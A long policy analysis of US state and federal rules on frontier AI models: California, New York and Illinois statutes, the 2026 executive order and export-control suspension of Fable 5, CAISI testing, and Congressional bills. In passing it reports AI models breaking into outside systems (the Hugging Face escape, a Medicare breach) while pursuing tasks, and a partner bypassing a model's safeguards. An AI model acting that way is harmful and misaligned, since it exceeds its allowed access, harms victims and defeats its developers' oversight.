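SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs training jobs and notices something alarming may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a violation of law, but SB 53 does not prohibit a developer from training a very dangerous model, so there may be no violation to report. Illinois copies most of SB 53's protections. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have only general employment law.

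In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue above which a developer counts as large. A fine of that size would not deter a company that expected to gain months on its rivals by skipping a review, although the publicity might.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, a requirement that California and New York had dropped from their bills. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but CSIS reports that fierce opposition led legislators to remove it. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls its audit requirement a first for a US state AI law.

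Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

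The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, release reports, summaries and honest statements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test the models or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass.

An audit of this kind can still catch a lot. If a framework promised a risk review before extensive internal use, an auditor could ask for the date of the review and the date staff got access, and check that the review came first. No official in California can routinely make such checks. However, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do with their accountants, so a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

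Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Illinois attorney general can request access to the report, but that version may also be redacted, so the auditor may be the only outsider with a legal right to see everything.

### Where the laws are weak on internal models

Kwon and Casper examined SB 53 and the RAISE Act before Illinois passed its law. They found three weaknesses: the scope is unclear, the review dates are fixed while the models keep changing, and regulators can't see what happens inside the companies.

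The scope is unclear because neither statute defines "extensively". The word might refer to how many employees use a model, how long they use it, how many company systems it connects to or how far the company relies on its work. Twenty researchers might try a new model in one week and 200 the next, and a month later it might be checking every change to the company's code. The company decides at which of these points its review is due. However, Kwon and Casper warn that a precise definition could burden legitimate research if the line is badly drawn.

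New York's law also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A developer could avoid the law for an internal model by blocking access from its New York office, much as a company could avoid the EU's AI Act by blocking access from Dublin.

Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem of fixed dates with a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily through February, with fine-tuning, new tools and new ways of working. By March the system may be substantially different, even though each change was too small to matter under the company's own criteria.

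For example, suppose the company finishes its assessment on 31 January, and each day's work in February raises the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities by 1%. The framework counts a change as substantial only if it raises the score by at least 10%. No single day's work comes near that, but after 28 days the score has risen by about 32% (1.01^28 ≈ 1.32). At the end of March the company sends the state a summary of its January assessment. The summary can be accurate and still describe a model that the company stopped using two months earlier.

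Better drafting would fix part of this. If the framework compared each version with the last one assessed rather than the previous day's, the model would pass the 10% mark on 10 February, since 1.01^10 is about 1.105. A developer could write that rule today, but the statutes don't require it.

The statutes are weaker here than the example suggests. The provision on substantial modifications covers the public reports due at release, so even a change that the company itself calls substantial doesn't require a new release report if nobody outside the company gets the model. The EU's Code is somewhat stronger because it links new evaluations to events such as extra tools or more run-time computing. However, Kwon and Casper point out that the company still judges whether such changes undermine its earlier safety case.

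Regulators have limited information about the companies, which makes both problems harder to correct. The states receive summaries but not the underlying test data or logs, and neither statute gives officials an independent way to check the summaries. New York learns from registration which companies to watch, but not what models they have. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and officials who have never seen normal operations have little to compare them with. Illinois's auditors will fill part of this gap from 2028, but the audit doesn't define "extensively" or make companies reassess a changing model more often.

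### What METR could see at Anthropic

The evaluator METR did some of this checking in 2026, at Anthropic's invitation and without any legal power. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. These staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

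METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a public capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

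*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

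In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

California, New York and Illinois forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a case claiming that the August wording broke this ban would be hard to win. An estimate of 1.97 is less than two, and the ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An attorney general would also have needed to know that the private version was less confident, which the public learned only because Anthropic had let METR read it.

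Readers of METR's own report face a similar limit. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

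Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The autumn work dealt directly with what makes research faster, which is what a leading company most wants to keep from its rivals.

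Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. This protects its commercial interests, but it is also a safety argument, because anyone who fears a race between AI companies should not want one company's methods to speed up the rest. The argument is much weaker against showing the evidence to a public official who must keep it confidential than against publishing it. None of the three state laws gives officials a routine right to see this evidence.

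Illinois's auditors would be better placed than the officials to enforce the ban on misleading statements, because they could compare both versions of a risk report. But the developer may redact trade secrets from the published audit, so the public could again get a conclusion without most of the evidence.

Access also has limits that no statute can remove. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A regulator who reads a summary every three months will know far less than an evaluator who spent eleven weeks inside the company and still could not rule out a figure of 1.3 or 3.

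### Results so far

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force during 2026. Its visible results are the frameworks and release reports on developers' websites. It is hard to say how much of this the law caused, because the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, according to the text of SB 53. The law did make large developers liable, from January, to penalties for breaking their own frameworks.

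The public can see little of the rest of the system. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The state's first summary of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined, is due from 1 January 2027, when the attorney general must also begin a similar yearly report on whistleblowers. New York's first report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Until California's summary appears, the public has no official count of the incidents that developers have reported there, and even then an anonymised total may not show whether the break-ins of 2026 were among them. The attorney general's investigations may also stay private, although a lawsuit would be public.

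President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to CSIS, the order also outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. The order does not cancel any state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

All three states let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following federal rules instead, provided the rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and the state has designated them. Illinois would extend this to the rest of its statute, but only if the federal rules also required independent audits.

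## Federal control of model releases in 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI that could replace these state rules. In 2026 the Trump administration instead influenced releases through a voluntary testing scheme, private requests to companies and, in one case, an export-control order. These measures gave officials a strong say in who could use a new model and when. They had little effect on training or internal use, although commitments that several companies made in the autumn may affect both.

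### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April persuaded the administration that it needed a way to examine new models. An order drafted in May would have given the government 90 days to examine each one. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), President Trump rejected that draft over fears that it would stifle innovation, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, reportedly dropped his opposition once officials cut the period to 30 days.

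Trump signed the revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. Under Section 3(c), none of these provisions authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

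The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be long before the public gets it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners can have exclusive access. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

The scheme also starts late, because its 30 days are counted back from a release. Anthropic gave outside partners access to Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the order had been in force, the government's 30 days would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview, and only if the company had volunteered the model. The government would get no such period for a model that its developer never released.

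### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had just released to the public, with safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

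The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account, as given by Sacks, that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. According to the statement, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and it had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

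Outsiders can't settle this because the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good argument against singling out Fable. But a demonstration on easy flaws doesn't show what the same technique would find in harder code, and Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back.

On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that access returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

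OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. On 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch.

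Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had seen it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release the framework.

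### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as goods. Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

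BIS usually imposes controls by publishing a rule. It can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS used such a letter in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China and Russia, and the June letter was of the same type. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter had two legal grounds. One is a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

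The letter went well beyond the countries in that regulation and applied to every foreign person, so a Canadian paralegal needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

It is also doubtful that a customer who types a question into a model has received an export, because the customer gets only an answer and never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside its control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it had none. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares model access with ordinary programs, whose object code (the form that a computer runs) is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can sometimes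 work back from it to the source code.

The government has two possible answers. The first is that foreign rivals can train their own models on a model's replies, so access may gradually give away the technology. The second is that the replies may also count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. The second answer is more promising, but it would justify controls on dangerous replies more easily than a ban on every foreign user, which would also block harmless uses such as help with a spreadsheet. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for a broad suspension. If officials think foreigners can unlock a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and examine the technical merits later.

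The law is much clearer about weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would not affect most customers, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, but would bar some of the company's own researchers. Export law can therefore restrict development, as the June letter briefly did. But it restricts researchers by nationality, so an American team could have gone on training a more dangerous successor to Mythos 5 while a Canadian colleague was barred from helping to repair its safeguards.

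#### Notice and appeal

Anthropic got no formal notice before the letter took effect, although officials had already asked it to hold the models back. Anthropic said the letter gave no details about the security concern.

BIS also faced few internal checks. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that such letters do not need the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on licence applications. BIS could choose which company and models to control, what to exempt and when to end the controls. It did not have to apply the same controls to a rival's equally capable model.

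A company in this position can apply for a licence or negotiate, as Anthropic did. Export regulations also generally allow an appeal within 45 days, but it goes to the under secretary in charge of BIS, who in this case was Kessler. Going to court is difficult because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argued in a lawsuit on 23 June that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls were lifted a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether using a model is an export.

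### What CAISI tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main tester of frontier models outside the intelligence agencies. It belongs to the Commerce Department's standards institute and began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and other developers joined in May 2026, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026).

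The agreements are voluntary and give the centre access to major new models before and after release. Its staff assign a model tasks and measure how well it performs them. In late 2024, they and the UK's institute jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The centre's staff also test separately whether they can defeat a model's safeguards.

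When a test finds a problem, the centre tells the company, and the company decides what to do. In 2025 the centre's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product already on sale, which a skilled attacker could have used to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The agreements worked well in this case because the company wanted the flaws fixed. They do not let the centre delay a release or stop a training run, and they do not require the centre to publish its findings.

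When members of Congress asked who had assessed Fable 5, Kessler pointed to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS. If a company shows CAISI that its safeguards fail, BIS can now order it to withdraw the model. That gives companies a reason to be careful about what they show the testers. But avoiding the tests also carries a risk. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the June order.

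A good test result offers limited protection. Anthropic says that government testers, the UK institute and private firms together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch, but the letter still came soon afterwards.

The June order assigns the classified hacking test to the NSA and limits CAISI's parent institute to consultation. It also calls for help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so it would reveal little about biological weapons or a model's ability to do AI research.

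### Training, internal use and the White House Accord

On 21 July, 13 days after the reported clearance of GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. The clearance concerned who could use the model. Neither it nor any other federal measure up to that point set conditions on how any company isolated its tests.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, comes closer to covering development. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which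 owns the AI developer xAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These commitments concern how a company runs itself, so they could apply to a model that nobody outside the company will ever use. An auditor might check who approved a training run or whether a test network was sealed. Whether auditors check such things depends on the standards, which are due a month after the companies have to hire their auditors. If the standards deal mainly with release decisions, the audits probably will too.

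The Accord's auditors should start work well before the ones Illinois will require from 2028. But the Accord is voluntary, while Illinois can fine a developer that refuses an audit. A company that broke a public promise to hire an auditor might face a claim for deceiving consumers, and it would also have to consider what happened to Anthropic in June.

### Other powers the government already has

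Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs. In a 2024 memo, the Institute for Law & AI assessed this use and looked for other statutes that could help the government track and license frontier models. It concluded that several of these statutes could apply to parts of development, but that they could not support a complete system without new legislation.

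Federal contracts are among the more practical options. The president can set policy for government purchasing, and courts usually accept conditions that are reasonably closely related to economy and efficiency. A contract could require an AI company to follow set practices in training, or to get a review before publishing any sufficiently advanced model. A company could avoid these conditions by giving up government work. The government might discourage this by barring its contractors from dealing with companies that refuse the conditions. The memo calls that approach novel but likely to survive in court. Conditions on grants are harder for a president to impose alone, because Congress controls federal spending.

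The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand confidential business information for an industry study without alleging that anyone broke the law. This would help with unreleased models, since the commission could ask what a company is training. The FTC can also sue over unfair practices likely to cause consumers substantial injury. It has used this power to make companies improve their data security and accept audits, and some settlements have required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data. But Congress wrote the statute to protect consumers, so it is poorly suited to models that have no customers. According to the memo, the FTC showed little sign in 2024 of wanting to take on AI safety, though its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in suggests that its interest has grown.

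Another part of the Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved. Rivals could use it to share safety information, or to agree on a pace for larger training runs, without fear of being prosecuted as a cartel. Such an agreement would not bind a company that stayed out. The Act's powers were due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed them.

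Export controls could go further than the June letter did, for example by requiring a licence to publish certain weights online. This would raise free-speech objections, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. According to the memo, weights may be easier to restrict than source code because people cannot read them. Even so, an export rule would seldom stop an American company from training a model with American staff for its own use.

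The memo also describes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as one of the more promising powers, and the other powers in this table as less promising. Biden's order had already relied on the Act for proposed checks on foreign cloud customers.

| Existing power | How it might reach development | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Make safety checks a condition of dealings with foreigners; make cloud companies identify foreign customers who train large models | Needs an emergency that comes at least largely from abroad; exempts "informational materials" |
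| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize data centres in a war or national emergency | Concerns radio stations and devices that could aid navigation; no president has used it |
| Atomic Energy Act | Require permits for models able to work out secret nuclear-weapons data | Free-speech challenges; hard to prove in advance what a developer had reason to believe |
| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Ask a court to block a model that would help people make such weapons | Developer may not be "knowingly" assisting; no precedent |
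| Controls on dangerous pathogens | Impose safeguards on models that could help someone obtain them | The health department reads its own power narrowly |
| Foreign-investment review | Block foreign stakes in AI developers | Examines investors, not training |
| Copyright law | Stop training on protected works by court order | Training may be fair use; Congress would probably step in |

Of these, contract conditions and FTC studies seem the most useful for internal models, because neither requires a sale, a foreigner or a declared emergency. An FTC study could reveal a dangerous training run but not stop it. Contract conditions could stop one, but only at a company that wanted the government's business.

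### The administration's reasons and its critics

In the June order, the administration says it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced models raise new national security questions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and maintain America's lead in AI. Kessler defended the letter to Anthropic as the product of the government's own risk assessment and told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

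Acting quickly and privately has some advantages. Anthropic's models went from internal review to a major security concern within months, and a formal rule can take longer than that to write. A private letter also keeps attackers from learning which safeguard has failed. But the need for speed explains an emergency order better than it explains a standing framework that remained secret for months after officials finished it.

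Some critics think the administration has created a licensing system without rules. Adam Conner, who wrote both the *Lawfare* article on the framework and the Center for American Progress analysis, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. He warns that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's for political reasons. Critics on the right have similar worries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), suspects that taking down Anthropic had become a priority. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain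 risk after it refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

This was not strictly an approval regime, because no federal law barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 without permission. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 without permission. But after 12 June a developer that ignored a request to wait could expect a letter of its own, as Kessler's remark about tools made fairly explicit. For a company planning a launch, this differs little in practice from licensing, mainly in that a licensing statute would normally set out what the applicant had to prove and how to appeal.

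Most of these critics think the government should have some power over releases. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and Anthropic's statement supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the June action was arbitrary and came after customers had begun to rely on the model, but it concedes that some licensing may be necessary.

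Other critics find the order too weak. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praises the classified test as a sturdier foundation than Biden's order provided, because it would measure when a model had become dangerous. A longer version in Just Security says the administration then undermined the test by refusing to make it binding. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had earlier suggested vetting models like drugs, an idea that section 3(c) of the order rules out. The Brennan Center adds that the order does not specify what happens if the 30 days end before the testers have finished, or if they and the company disagree; on paper, the company can go ahead in either case.

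The two complaints are compatible because they concern different companies. The federal government has strong power, with few published limits, over developers that need American customers. But a developer that wants to keep a model for its own research can decline the tests, and a threat to block the model's release would have little effect.

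## Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would give the federal government clearer legal powers over frontier models, and some would cover training and internal use. None has become law. The bills differ mainly in when a company's duties begin, whether anyone could stop a model that its developer never releases, and how far they would override (pre-empt) state law. The table compares three of them.

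| Proposal | What starts the duties | Power to stop a model | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate) | Developing a model above a compute threshold | Bars release by developers that do not take part in federal testing | No known effect | Introduced 29 September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (House) | Starting to train a model above 10^26 operations | Commerce secretary could suspend development, internal use or release | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Referred to two committees on 23 July 2026 |
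| Senate negotiators' draft | Designing a product, according to press reports | Government could block release, subject to a court challenge | Overrides state laws on certain risks | In negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |

### The 2025 bill and its enforcement gap

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act the day Newsom signed SB 53. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that every developer above the compute threshold would have to join before putting a model on the market. The programme would test for scheming and loss of control, among other things. The department could also demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than the summaries state officials receive.

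Kwon and Casper find a mismatch between two of the bill's definitions. Section 3(7) defines a covered developer broadly, as anyone developing an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", while section 3(8) defines deployment narrowly, as releasing a system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Section 4(a) requires all covered developers to take part in the programme and hand over materials on request, but the ban in section 4(b) applies only to deployment. If a company used 10^26 operations to train a model for automating its own research, it would arguably have to take part, but the ban would not apply if the model never left the company.

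The department would also have to know which companies have covered models before it could use its right to demand weights and data, and the bill does not require companies to disclose that they have one. Kwon and Casper think a company could break section 4(a) for years undetected unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

The flaw matters less for a company that already sells models. The department would know about Anthropic and OpenAI and could ask them about their prototypes. A company that refused might be barred from releasing its next product, because the ban applies to developers that do not comply with section 4(a). A laboratory with no products would have little to lose by refusing.

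### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump's executive order on voluntary testing. According to Roll Call reporter Allison Mollenkamp, the draft would require developers above a $500 million threshold to write safety frameworks that cover the risks of internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would also write CAISI into law. The draft also covers unrelated subjects such as AI education and data-centre energy.

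Industry, civil society and labour groups soon opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written, mainly because it would override too much state law.

Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the new bill as legislative text for one part of the draft. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of developers and a test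 based on spending.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
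| Large | Over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; send the Commerce Department summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

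A new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department would run the system. The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The state laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million in total.

Much of this resembles the state laws, but the bill is stricter in several places. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer decide for themselves how little to promise. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally at all, whereas the state laws address internal use only when it is "extensive". If a company redacted a document before publishing it, the under secretary would get the full version.

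The bill also drops the requirement of death or injury for two kinds of reportable incident: any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control". The escape into Hugging Face would probably have been reportable. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if that was a loss of control, its report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before it wrote to Services Australia. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a company could argue that a model which broke into a computer while pursuing its assigned task was never out of control. The bill would require the company to report to the Commerce Department but not to warn the victim.

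Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a narrower House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, as well as security breaches and safety incidents. The department would set the thresholds for which models are covered, after consulting developers. If the bill had been law and the thresholds had covered GPT-6 Astra, officials would have known of its possible critical hacking capabilities by 14 August, 20 days before the launch.

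#### Who might escape the FRONTIER Act

The spending test is meant to catch laboratories that spend heavily and sell little, but a developer must also meet the $50 million revenue test to count as large. The bill may therefore reveal less about what Safe Superintelligence, a secretive start-up, is doing than the LessWrong post predicts. A start-up that had spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would not have to register or write a framework, unless interest on its investors' money counted towards the $50 million. The bill does not define revenue.

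Under the bill, a frontier model must be "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce and must have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model halfway through its first training run may meet neither condition. The drafters clearly wanted to cover training, since a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of such a model, but a developer could use the narrower wording to fight an order to stop a run.

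The under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. Raising them would protect small companies as computing gets cheaper, but only Congress could lower the compute threshold as better training methods reduce the compute a model needs.

#### Judging whether safeguards are adequate

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would check whether a company follows its own framework, as Illinois will require an auditor to do from 2028. The verifier would also judge whether the framework is good enough for both internal use and release. Verifiers would need a federal licence and independence from the AI industry. They would see unredacted records, report at least every six months, and send each report to the under secretary and the company at the same time. A verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the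 commerce secretary.

A company would have 14 days to answer a verifier's recommendations in writing. It could reject them without breaking the act, although the department's rules could require some corrections. Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may persuade more firms to become verifiers but removes one reason to do the work carefully.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first reviews might not begin until mid-2028. The licensing rules would be due by 30 June 2027, and companies would then have a year from the date of the first licence to hire a verifier.

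### Stopping a model under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". No federal or state law in force gives an official this power over an unreleased model so explicitly. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not escape it by distilling the model into a new one. A company that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed one could face up to ten years in prison.

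The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary would have to justify the order and would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If the secretary had used this procedure against Anthropic on 12 June 2026 instead of sending the export-control letter, Anthropic would have received written reasons and access to the evidence. It would have had until 22 June to request a hearing, and the provisional order would have lapsed by 27 July. But until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could have reviewed it only on constitutional grounds. The real controls lasted 18 days, so a similar episode under the bill could also end before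 a judge considered the merits.

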